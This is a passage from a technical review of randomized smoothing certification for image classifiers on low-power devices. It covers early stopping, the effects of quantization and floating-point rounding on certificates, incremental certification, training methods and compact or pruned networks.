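| First network: doubling-style updates | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| First network: betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Retrained network: staged tests | 4,150 | 2,266 | 4,760 |
| Retrained network: doubling-style updates | 2,665 | 1,674 | 3,717 |
| Retrained network: betting | 2,206 | 1,665 | 3,932 |

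With the first network, betting used 73% fewer passes than the staged tests at a radius of 0.5 and 54% fewer at a radius of 2. With the retrained network, the savings were only 47% and 17%. The average number of passes for betting at a radius of 0.5 also rose from 531 to 2,206, although only the training run had changed. As in the staged tests, a few images close to the threshold probably account for most of the passes, so small changes in the network can change the average a lot. A developer would therefore need to measure the average on the network they plan to ship rather than rely on the figure of 531.

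The savings in time were smaller than those in passes. For the first network at a radius of 0.5, the time per image fell from 0.13 seconds to 0.05, a 62% reduction. The software filled its batches of 100 with passes for several undecided images at once. A phone that certifies a single photograph can't do this, so it must either use small, inefficient batches or run more passes than it needs. A microcontroller that runs one pass at a time can stop as soon as the bound allows.

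Not every published formula for stopping at any time is safe to copy. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an error margin of √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)) after n yes-or-no samples from a language model, where δ plays the role of α. For a noisy vote with p_A near 1, this margin is wider than necessary. After 1,000 unanimous votes it certifies only 1.47σ, compared with 2.29σ for the betting method. Yet it is also slightly too narrow to hold indefinitely. The failure probabilities it allows after 1, 2, 4 and 8 samples are δ, δ/2, δ/3 and δ/4, and the sum of this series grows without limit instead of staying within δ. If the true probability is one half, the bound will eventually fail.

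### The fewest passes any method can use

No method can avoid using many passes near the threshold. Voráček shows that the width of the best confidence sequence after t passes shrinks in proportion to

√((ln(1/α) + ln ln t)/t)

and that no other sequence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The number of passes therefore has to grow at least with the inverse square of the gap between p_A and the threshold. The version with doubling updates achieves this rate. The proof for the betting version has ln t in place of ln ln t, which is slightly worse, although betting usually needed fewer passes in the experiments.

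For an exact minimum, Voráček uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald described in 1947. This test is optimal but has to know the true p_A in advance, so a real device cannot run it. If p is the threshold, any method that eventually certifies every qualifying input needs an average of at least

ln(1/α) / (p_A ln(p_A/p) + (1 − p_A) ln((1 − p_A)/(1 − p)))

passes. For a target radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 and α = 0.001, this works out as follows:

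| p_A | True radius | Minimum average passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | about 830 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | about 40,000 |

On easy inputs, existing methods already use close to the minimum number of samples, so better statistics can save little. To save more, a developer has to change the network so that fewer inputs fall near the threshold, or accept that some qualifying inputs won't get a certificate.

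### Why another comparison found smaller savings

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested two adaptive schemes as baselines for a surrogate network. With a maximum of 10,000 passes, they averaged 5,883 and 7,281 passes on CIFAR-10, savings of only 41% and 27%. But they had a harder task than Voráček's, because they estimated the largest radius rather than checking whether it reached a target, and their settings aimed to lose only about 1% of that radius. When the settings allowed a loss of about 5%, the averages fell to 2,373 and 2,758.

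The results agree well with those of Chen and colleagues, who also tested a version of their method that limits the loss to a percentage of the radius. On ImageNet, this version used about 70% of the full budget when the allowed loss was 1%, and about a third when it was 5%.

The scheme that averaged 7,281 passes is described as inspired by Voráček, but it does not use a confidence sequence. It pauses after every 1,000 passes and predicts whether more would noticeably increase the radius. It then calculates an ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit when it stops, even though the votes influenced when that happened. The bias is probably small, because the stopping rule depends on how precise the estimate is, not on whether the limit has reached a desired value. Park and colleagues also evaluated their certificates at α = 0.25, which allows up to one in four to be false. Their figures are therefore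 a poor guide to how many passes a valid confidence sequence needs at α = 0.001.

### Worst cases and deadlines

A user might have to wait much longer than the average. With the staged tests at a target of 0.25, the average of 4,900 passes would take about 24 seconds on the iPhone 11. An input that goes through every stage would take ten and a half minutes, because it needs 131,200 passes, including the pilot. A confidence sequence without a limit on passes could run even longer, because an input exactly at the threshold may never get a decision.

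An attacker can deliberately produce inputs near the certification threshold. If a clean input has a true radius of 1.0 and the target is 0.5, a change of size 0.5 can be enough to move it to the threshold. An attacker who has extracted the weights can estimate p_A precisely on their own computer and adjust the input until it is close enough. The certificate stays valid, but the device loses the time and energy savings from early stopping. A real-time system therefore has to plan for the maximum number of passes rather than the average.

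The simplest protection is a hard cap on the number of passes, after which the device treats an undecided input as uncertified. The cap leads to more abstentions but does not weaken the guarantee, because it can only remove certificates. With a target radius of 0.5, σ = 1 and a cap of 1,000 passes, the betting method will typically leave inputs with a true radius between 0.5 and about 0.70 undecided. With a single Clopper-Pearson check after 1,000 passes, that range would be smaller, from 0.5 to about 0.63.

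If the device runs the betting method at the full α and then tries an ordinary Clopper-Pearson check at the cap, the total failure level could reach 2α. To avoid this, it can split α between the two. With half for each, a unanimous vote certifies 2σ after 490 passes instead of 459, but the final check at 1,000 passes can certify up to 2.43σ, compared with the betting method's 2.29σ.

A confidence sequence can also return a smaller radius when the device runs out of time. If a phone has to answer after 200 unanimous passes, the betting method certifies 1.65σ, even if the target was 2σ. A phone that always uses all its time would do better with a single Clopper-Pearson check, which certifies 1.83σ from the same votes. Early stopping is therefore most useful on devices where saving energy or shortening the typical wait matters more than getting the largest radius by a deadline.

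## Does a certificate survive 8-bit arithmetic, rounding and compression?

Early stopping reduces the number of noisy passes, and compressing the base classifier can make each pass faster. In tests on a desktop CPU, 8-bit networks ran 3.5 to 5.4 times as fast as the originals. However, a certificate applies only to the exact network whose predictions were used to compute it, so the compressed version needs its own.

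### Why a compressed network needs its own certificate

Neural networks normally store their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits and an exponent, like scientific notation. Quantization replaces these with integers, usually 8-bit ones with 256 possible values. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Both methods slightly change the network's outputs, which can change its vote on a noisy copy of the input when the top two classes have similar scores.

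Suppose the original network has a top-class probability of 0.99 on some input, which gives a true radius of 2.33σ. If the compressed network classifies 1% of the noisy copies differently, the probability could fall to 0.98 and the radius to 2.05σ. The original radius would then be too large for the compressed network. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) also warn in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* that guarantees may not hold after pruning or quantization, because the result is a different model.

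A per-input certificate that the device calculates with its compressed network is valid for that network, because CERTIFY counts that network's own votes. But if a developer measures certified accuracy with the original network on a server and then ships a compressed one, the measurement may not hold for the shipped network. The simplest remedy is to run the server tests on the compressed network, with the same integer arithmetic as the device.

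### Integer randomized smoothing

Some low-power chips can only calculate with integers. An 8-bit network runs on them, but ordinary smoothing still needs floating-point numbers for the Gaussian noise and the radius. Lin and colleagues removed both in their 2021 method:

1. Train the network with simulated 8-bit rounding and noisy images, so that it learns to tolerate both.
2. For each noisy pass, add noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which takes only evenly spaced values. The probability of a value a is proportional to exp(−a²/2σ²).
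3. Count the votes and calculate a lower limit on p_A, as in CERTIFY.
4. Look up the radius in a table calculated in advance from the discrete distribution.

The device can combine steps 3 and 4 in one table, because with a fixed sample budget the radius depends only on the number of votes. For 1,000 passes at α = 0.001, the table has 451 entries and takes up less than a kilobyte. A table also works with the ordinary radius formula, so a chip without floating-point arithmetic doesn't need a new one.

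On a desktop CPU, the integer method took 55.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 194.4 for ordinary smoothing with a floating-point network. On Caltech-101, it took 29.5 seconds instead of 159.9. These times amount to speedups of 3.5 and 5.4 times, while the paper claims four to five. It claims the same speedup on mobile devices, but its text gives only the floating-point time for the iPhone 11, which is over eight minutes. That speedup would reduce the time to about two minutes. As noted earlier, none of these times can include drawing the discrete noise with the slow algorithm that the paper describes.

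The speedup probably comes almost entirely from the 8-bit network rather than from the discrete noise. To see how the noise affects accuracy, Lin and colleagues also tested an 8-bit network with ordinary continuous noise. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| σ | Network and noise | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Floating-point, continuous | 62% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
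| 0.25 | 8-bit, discrete | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 8-bit, continuous | 59% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | Floating-point, continuous | 54% | 43% | 22% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 8-bit, discrete | 52% | 39% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 8-bit, continuous | 43% | 33% | 18% | 6% |
| 1.00 | Floating-point, continuous | 39% | 33% | 22% | 15% |
| 1.00 | 8-bit, discrete | 35% | 28% | 18% | 12% |
| 1.00 | 8-bit, continuous | 19% | 14% | 9% | 5% |

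The integer method lost up to five percentage points compared with the floating-point network. On Caltech-101 it sometimes did better, for example 52% against 41% at a radius of 2.0, but with only 100 test images such differences are not very reliable.

In *ARQ*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a quantized network with continuous noise. At σ = 0.5 and with computation equivalent to 8 bits, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the floating-point network's at every radius they tested. Training therefore seems to matter more than the type of noise, and the poor results for continuous noise don't show that 8-bit networks need discrete noise.

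### A gap in the proof

The radii from integer smoothing rest on a faulty proof. In ordinary smoothing, the worst-case classifier depends only on how far the noise reaches in the direction of the attacker's change. With continuous Gaussian noise, this distance follows the same bell curve in every direction. Lin and colleagues assume that discrete noise has the same property, which lets them use one table for all attacks.

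The assumption is false because the spacing of points on a grid depends on direction. If an attacker changes one pixel, the noise in that direction moves in whole steps, but if they change two pixels equally, it moves in multiples of 0.71 steps. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found a related contradiction: the table returns the same radius for a range of probabilities, while the proof needs each probability to have its own boundary. They could not verify that the method is correct.

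The theorem can fail when the noise is very small. Suppose σ equals one brightness step and p_A is 0.942. In one dimension, 94.1% of the noise values are at most one step, so the table gives the next value, two steps, as the radius. Suppose an attacker then changes three pixels by one step each, a distance of 1.73. If the base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to that change, the winner's share drops to about 0.45. The smoothed classifier's answer can therefore change inside the supposedly certified radius.

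At practical noise levels the error is probably negligible. With increments of 1/255, σ = 0.25 is about 64 increments, and the table should overstate the radius by at most about half an increment, or 0.002. But this is an estimate, and a certificate requires a proof. Every stated radius depends on the faulty step, though the measured speeds and the plain accuracy do not.

A developer who has already built a system with discrete Gaussian noise can use a weaker formula that avoids the step:

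R = σ√(−ln(4p(1 − p)))

Here p is the lower limit on p_A. The formula comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If an attacker changes the input by whole steps, the divergence between the old and new noisy copies is exactly ‖δ‖²/2σ², whatever the direction of the change. Lowering the winner's share from p to one half requires a divergence of at least −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). Setting the two expressions equal gives the radius. For p = 0.99, the radius is 1.80σ instead of 2.33σ, so the repair reduces it by a little over a fifth.

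### False certificates from rounding

The proof for ordinary smoothing is sound but assumes exact real numbers. A processor rounds every sum, so the last digits of a noisy pixel can reveal the pixel's original value.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds noise to a pixel with the value 0.824, giving a result near 0.03. The noise must have been about −0.79, and the computer can store numbers of that size only in steps of 0.001, so the result could be 0.033 or 0.034 but not 0.0331. If the pixel had been 0, the result would equal the noise, which could be 0.0331. A classifier can therefore use an input of 0.0331 to rule out 0.824 as the original pixel value.

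Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that exploits rounding in ordinary floating-point numbers. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the input. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies of the value 210/255, every vote goes to class 1, and smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26. This certificate is false because an input of 0 is within that radius, about 0.8 away, but gets only 46% of its votes for class 1, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0. The radius of 1.26 comes from a simple statistical bound. The tighter Clopper-Pearson bound would give a false radius of 1.9.

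Voráček and Hein used the same trick on images to construct a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, grouped into two classes, though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with a normal network to pass a robustness test on known images, much as some car makers programmed engines to detect emissions tests.

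Ordinary networks don't seem to have this problem. When Voráček and Hein compared standard smoothing with a repaired version on 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy differed by at most one percentage point at any radius. They recommend the repair anyway, because the lack of a known failure doesn't prove that a certificate is correct.

The risk is greater with the 16-bit floating-point format that phone accelerators often use. Its rounding errors are around 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁸ for the 32-bit format. An 8-bit network has some protection because it rounds the noisy image much more coarsely, which erases most of the revealing digits. Voráček and Hein estimate that, with 32-bit noise and rounding to about 0.01, the small errors could not affect any pixel in 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images, or in 86% of noisy ImageNet images.

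Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably correct for rounding errors. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked certificates that use no noise, including exact ones for linear classifiers and a well-known verifier for neural networks. They found adversarial examples inside the computed radius for more than half of random linear classifiers and for up to 15% of the images they tested on a neural network. The rounding errors ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, depending on the data and the model, and some attacks still succeeded after they subtracted 0.1 from the radius. Their solution is interval arithmetic, which calculates lower and upper bounds on the true value of every result.

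Jin and colleagues also report attacks on randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them. The attacks appear to have repeatedly adjusted an input until one noisy vote changed. If someone tries enough inputs near a tie, the vote can change by chance even when the certificate is valid.

### Sampling rounded noise exactly

Voráček and Hein's repair treats rounding as part of the base classifier. It rounds the noisy image to whole brightness steps before passing it to the network. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues covers any base classifier, including one that starts by rounding, so the certified radius is still the full σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

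The device never has to create the continuous noise. It can draw the rounded value directly:

1. For each whole step a, calculate in advance the share of the bell curve between a − ½ and a + ½. Store the running totals as 64-bit integers.
2. For each pixel, draw a random 64-bit integer and find where it falls among the stored totals. This gives the noise in whole steps.
3. Add the noise to the pixel and limit the result to a fixed range.

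This distribution differs slightly from the discrete Gaussian. Each of its probabilities is an area under the continuous curve, so the proof for continuous noise also applies to it. Every step on the device still uses integers, which was the aim of integer smoothing. For a developer starting from scratch, it is a better choice than the discrete Gaussian.

In the misleading example, the repaired method certifies a radius of only 0.6, which no longer reaches the input where the class changes. The method still needs good random numbers. Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no practical test can distinguish from true randomness.

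The method works best for inputs that already consist of whole steps, such as photographs. For other inputs, such as sound features, the device can round the input to a grid first and subtract the rounding distance from the radius. With 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 0.001, this distance is at most 0.028. (The paper gives 0.055, which is twice the correct result.)

Voráček and Hein describe the extra cost as negligible, but that is only true if many images share the same noise. These are their times per image on a server GPU:

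| Dataset and passes | Standard smoothing | Exact noise, shared by all images | Exact noise, fresh for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 passes | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 passes | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

A phone that certifies one photograph at a time would need the last column's approach, which took 3 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 15 times as long on ImageNet. Much of the extra time probably comes from unoptimized code, because it amounts to 70 to 80 nanoseconds per noise value, which is slow for a large GPU. The stored table has about 3,600 entries for the widest noise range used on CIFAR-10, so a binary search finds the right entry in 12 comparisons. The table takes up 29 kilobytes, which many microcontrollers can hold.

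### When noise can be reused

Sharing noise between images is valid if nobody chose the images with knowledge of the noise. Each image's noisy passes are then still independent of each other, so its certificate is false with probability at most α. The expected number of false certificates stays the same, but the errors are no longer independent. Among 10,000 images, one set of noise might cause no false certificates and another might cause a hundred.

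Noise stored permanently on a phone fails this condition, because an attacker can extract it. But a phone could safely collect a batch of 20 photographs, then draw one new set of noise and use it for all of them, because the attacker would have had to choose the photographs before the noise existed.

Within a single certificate, each pass needs its own noise. A device that stores 100 noise images and cycles through them ten times gets 100 independent votes, not 1,000, so the Clopper-Pearson limit for 1,000 passes would be too high. Storing noise for 1,000 different passes on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 6 megabytes at two bytes per value. That fits easily on a phone but exceeds the 4.2 megabytes of internal memory in the STM32N6 microcontroller.

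Lin and colleagues used stored noise only for training, where it is harmless because training involves no statistical guarantee. A developer should not reuse that noise for certificates, because the network may have adapted to those draws and could get more votes on them than on fresh noise.

### Incremental certification

A developer often compares several compressed versions of a network and would have to certify each one on the whole test set. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reduce this work by reusing the results for the original network. For each test image, the method works as follows:

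1. Certify the original network in the usual way. Save its winning class, the lower limit on p_A, its vote on each noisy copy, and the random seeds that produced the noise.
2. Recreate some of the same noisy copies from the seeds and run the compressed network on them.
3. Count how often the two networks disagree, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper limit, ζ, on the true probability of disagreement.
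4. Subtract ζ from the old limit on p_A. If the result is above one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ).

The subtraction is valid because the compressed network can miss the winning class only if the original network also misses it or the two networks disagree. The failure levels add in the same way, so two limits at 0.001 each give a total of 0.002.

The method saves passes because a probability close to zero takes fewer samples to measure than one near the middle. Suppose the original network's limit is 0.90, for a radius of 1.28σ. If the compressed network agrees with the original on all 1,000 passes, ζ is 0.007 and the new radius is 1.24σ. Certifying the compressed network from scratch with 1,000 passes, 900 of them votes for the winner, would give a radius of only about 1.12σ.

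This advantage disappears when p_A is very close to 1, because the compressed network's vote share is then as easy to measure as the disagreement. Ugare and colleagues therefore certify an image from scratch if the old limit is above 0.99 on CIFAR-10 or 0.995 on ImageNet.

Their best reported result with 100,000 original passes and an 8-bit ResNet-110 was on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. Certifying 500 images to the same average radius took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, a speedup of 4.1. On ImageNet, the speedup was only 1.24 to 1.33. Smaller experiments with 10,000 original passes gave these average speedups:

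| Network and dataset | σ | 8-bit | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 2.65 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The speedup is smaller at low noise levels, where more inputs have a p_A near 1. Heavy pruning also reduces the speedup because the original and pruned networks disagree more often. With 20% of the weights removed from the ImageNet network, the average ζ was 0.08 to 0.09 at the two noise levels in the table, and the method was slower than certifying from scratch. The method also stops helping when the new run uses more than about 70% of the original number of passes, because its radius can never exceed the old one, whereas a fresh certificate with that many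 passes comes close to the full radius.

The 8-bit results may be too optimistic for microcontrollers. Ugare and colleagues used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which normally converts fully connected layers but leaves convolutions in floating point. Convolutions account for almost all the computation in a ResNet, so a network converted entirely to 8-bit could disagree with the original more often. But the reported disagreement for 8-bit networks, an average ζ mostly between 0.006 and 0.01, is about the lowest that 1,000 passes can establish, so the true rate in their tests could be much smaller.

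Incremental certification helps the developer but not the device, because it needs saved votes from the original network for every image, and a new photograph has none. To create them, the phone would have to run the slower original network thousands of times. Ugare and colleagues suggest distributing the saved results with a certified network, so that others can compress it further and certify their version on the same test images. The reported speedups leave out the time for certifying the original network, so a developer who has not already done this and needs only one compressed version is better off certifying that version directly.

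### Choosing the number of bits for each layer

Yang and colleagues used incremental certification to search for the best compression. Their program chooses a number of bits for each layer, fine-tunes the resulting network briefly, and estimates its average certified radius on 500 images with 500 passes each. It then uses the change in radius to improve its next choice. Reusing the original network's results made certification 1.32 times as fast. The search took 72 hours for ResNet-50 on two GPUs, but a developer only has to run it once. Yang and colleagues certified the final networks from scratch, so the published radii don't depend on the reused results.

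These are their ImageNet results with a cost equivalent to 4 bits per value:

| Network | σ | Average radius, original | Average radius, compressed | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.472 | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 62.4% | 61.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.914 | 0.916 | 45.4% | 46.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.457 | 0.385 | 67.0% | 62.0% |
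| MobileNetV2 | 0.50 | 0.668 | 0.576 | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.846 | 0.774 | 44.4% | 41.6% |

The compressed networks use only 1.5% of the original operations by the paper's measure, but a phone would run them less than 67 times as fast. The measure multiplies the bits per weight by the bits per layer input, so going from 32 bits to 4 in both cuts the count by a factor of 64. Many processors have no 4-bit arithmetic and would run these networks at 8-bit speed. The storage saving is more certain. ResNet-50 shrinks from 97 megabytes to about 13.

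ResNet-50 lost at most 3% of its average radius, while MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, lost 9 to 16%. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger loss to limited fine-tuning. MobileNetV2 also has far fewer weights than ResNet-50, so it may be less able to compensate for the rounding errors.

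## Can a small network vote as steadily as a large one?

Compression reduces the computation in each noisy pass. A base classifier whose votes agree more often needs fewer passes, because a higher top-class probability takes fewer votes to confirm. Some training methods raise this probability without adding work on the device. Larger networks, denoisers and ensembles can raise it too, but they make every pass slower.

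### What a steadier vote is worth

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the target radius is 0.75, so the device has to show that p_A is above 0.933. Two networks of the same speed classify the same image, one with p_A = 0.95 and the other with p_A = 0.99. At α = 0.001, they compare as follows:

| p_A | True radius | Passes before a typical vote certifies 0.75 | Time at the Cortex-M4's 173 ms per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
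| 0.95 | 0.82 | about 2,000 | 5.8 minutes |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | about 135 | 23 seconds |

The steadier network has a 41% larger radius and reaches the target with a fifteenth of the passes. It would still finish first if each of its passes took ten times as long. The advantage is smaller for easy targets. For a radius of 0.5, the steadier network needs about 40 passes and the other needs about 90.

The staged tests of Horváth and colleagues show the same effect on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. For a target radius of 0.25, a network trained only with noise averaged 4,900 passes per image, and one trained for steadier votes averaged 2,900. At a target of 0.75, the steadier network used more passes per image, 18,800 against 16,900, because fewer of its images failed early. But it certified 46% of images correctly instead of 30%, so it needed about 41,000 passes per correct certificate instead of 56,000.

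### Training for steadier votes

Training with noise teaches the network to classify noisy images correctly, but does not directly reward agreement between the noisy copies of one image. Several methods do more:

- **Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier** searches for a small change to each training image that raises the average error over several noisy copies. The network then trains on noisy copies of the changed image.
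- **Consistency regularization** adds a penalty when the network's class probabilities on one noisy copy differ from their average over all copies. A further term pushes that average towards a single class. Two copies per image are enough.
- **Direct maximization of the radius**, known as MACER, replaces the vote count, which changes in jumps, with the average of the network's class probabilities. This gives a smooth estimate of the radius that training can increase.

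None of these methods changes the network's size, so a pass on the device takes as long as before. But the developer has to train the network for longer. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) reports that adversarial training of a ResNet-110 took 46 times as long as ordinary training, and MACER took 21 times as long.

Sun and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, along with CAT-RS, a later method that treats easy and hard images differently. The first three columns of figures are their measurements at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 passes. The last two are estimates for smaller budgets, made with the conversion from the section on noisy passes:

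| Training | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 0.5, 100 passes | r = 1.0, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 31% | 19% |
| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 40% | 29% |
| Adversarial | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 40% | 29% |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 41% | 31% |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 43% | 35% |

At a radius of 1.0, the CAT-RS network should certify more images with 1,000 passes than the noise-trained network does with 100,000. This is one of the largest reductions in computation available on a phone, and it leaves the guarantee unchanged.

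However, the stronger training methods lower p_A on hard images. Sun and colleagues found that easy images (p_A above one half) had about half as much influence on training as hard ones in noise training, and more than four times as much in CAT-RS. A face-recognition network trained this way could have a large average radius and still never learn some people's faces. At a radius of 0.25, the stronger methods are also no better than noise training, which certifies 57.6% of the images.

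Much of the gain comes from concentrating training on easy images. Sun and colleagues dropped hard images partway through noise training and showed the network the easiest ones more often. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose to 32.4%, while plain accuracy stayed at 68.5%. At σ = 1.0, the same method lowered plain accuracy from 51.5% to 48.8%.

### Certified robustness transfer

A developer who already has one well-trained network can use it to train others. In certified robustness transfer, which Vaishnavi and colleagues propose, the existing network is the teacher and the new one is the student. Each training step adds noise to a batch of images, runs both networks on the noisy images, and adjusts the student to bring its class probabilities closer to the teacher's. Training does not use the correct labels. If the student matches the teacher on noisy images, it casts nearly the same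 votes and gets nearly the same radius.

The teacher in the main experiment was a ResNet-110 trained with SmoothMix, a method that uses blends of images and their adversarial versions. It certified 57.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, with σ = 0.25. The table compares its students with the same networks trained directly with SmoothMix:

| Network | Certified at r = 0.5, direct | Certified at r = 0.5, student | Training time, direct | Training time, student |
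|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 53.8% | 58.3% | 45.2 h | 4.8 h |
| DLA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 35.6 h | 3.5 h |
| RegNetX-200MF | 56.4% | 59.4% | 15.4 h | 3.4 h |

The students trained eight times as fast on average and certified slightly more images. Noise training is about as fast but gives worse results. With it, the RegNetX network trained in 3.1 hours and certified only 50.3% of images. The paper reports a total saving of 88% in training time, but this excludes the 19 hours spent training the teacher. Including them lowers the saving to 68%.

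The only saving is training time on the developer's GPU. The device still has to run the student on noisy copies of the input and count its votes, and a certificate takes as many passes as it would with any other network that has the same p_A.

Vaishnavi and colleagues did not test the case that would help a phone most, a large teacher with a much smaller student. They tested small teachers with large students, and the small teacher limited the student. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 that learned from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached an average radius of 0.684, the same as its teacher, while direct training gave 0.820. A student's design can also limit it. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer certified 53.7% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 58.0% for its ResNet-110 teacher, although direct training gave only 42.9%.

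### Small architectures

Small networks lose little on small images and more on large ones. The table gives average radii from Horváth and colleagues, Vaishnavi and colleagues, and, for MobileNetV2, the compression study by Yang and colleagues:

| Dataset and σ | Networks | Training | Small | Large | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | ResNet-20, ResNet-110 | Adversarial | 0.531 | 0.547 | 3% |
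| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | ResNet-20, ResNet-110 | Consistency | 0.528 | 0.546 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | ResNet-20, ResNet-110 | SmoothMix | 0.522 | 0.550 | 5% |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 0.684 | 0.820 | 17% |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.799 | 18% |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | MobileNetV2, ResNet-50 | See Yang and colleagues | 0.668 | 0.743 | 10% |

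These are averages, so they do not show at which radii the small networks lose certificates.

On CIFAR-10, a device with limited time should use the small network. ResNet-20 does about a sixth of the arithmetic of ResNet-110, so it could run 6,000 passes in the time ResNet-110 takes for 1,000. By Seferis and colleagues' rule of thumb, the extra passes raise the average radius by about 11%, which more than makes up for the small network's loss of 3 to 5%. When there is time for more than about 10,000 passes of the large network, extra passes add so little that the small network loses its advantage.

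On ImageNet, whether a smaller network is worth using depends on its architecture. ResNet-18 does a little under half the arithmetic of ResNet-50, but its average radius is 17 or 18% smaller. Doubling the passes from 500 to 1,000 recovers only part of that loss, because it raises the average radius by only about 10%. MobileNetV2 is the better choice for a phone, since it does less than a tenth of ResNet-50's arithmetic and loses only about 10% of the average radius. Its speed advantage is often smaller than the arithmetic suggests, because much of its running time goes to moving data.

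### Pruned networks

A developer can train a large network and prune it instead of designing a small one. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives every weight an importance score and trains the scores with the same robust objective as the network. It then removes the weights with the lowest scores, rather than the smallest weights, and retrains the rest.

They tested smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers against changes of up to 2 brightness steps in every value. Such a change has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so these figures amount to certified accuracy at about that radius:

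| Network and pruning method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, HYDRA | 61.1% | 60.7% | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| VGG-16, smallest weights | 61.1% | 59.6% | 56.8% | 44.1% |
| WideResNet-28-4, HYDRA | 63.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 56.0% |
| WideResNet-28-4, smallest weights | 63.3% | 61.0% | 59.9% | 49.1% |

Removing 95% of a network's weights with HYDRA lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing 99% lowers it by about seven. Quantizing the pruned networks to 8 bits lowered accuracy by less than another half a point.

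These results show how few weights a steady vote requires, but the pruned networks may not run much faster. HYDRA sets individual weights to zero throughout each layer. Most phone and microcontroller software still multiplies by these zeros, so the pruned network takes less storage but about as long per pass. Removing whole filters (groups of weights that each produce one output channel) saves time but reduces accuracy far more. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters from a VGG-16, its accuracy under attack fell from 51% to 38%, even with their method. This test used ordinary adversarial training without smoothing, so the loss under smoothing could differ.

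Networks that are already compact have fewer unnecessary weights to remove. In another test without smoothing, MobileNetV2 had only 39.7% plain accuracy with 99% of its weights removed, compared with 69.0% for ResNet-18.

*Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) reports that pruning raised certified accuracy by up to 24.5%, but this result does not apply to smoothing. The paper used a verifier that calculates bounds on the network's outputs, and pruning tightens those bounds. Smoothing only counts the network's votes, so it does not benefit from a simpler internal structure.

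### Denoisers

The highest certified accuracies come from much larger base classifiers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, but here it cleans each noisy copy in a single step. The theorem treats the two networks together as one base classifier, so the certificate's meaning doesn't change. The same denoiser works at any noise level, so there is no need to store separate weights for each σ.

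A single step leaves some errors behind. The cleaned image equals

x + σ(ε − ε̂)

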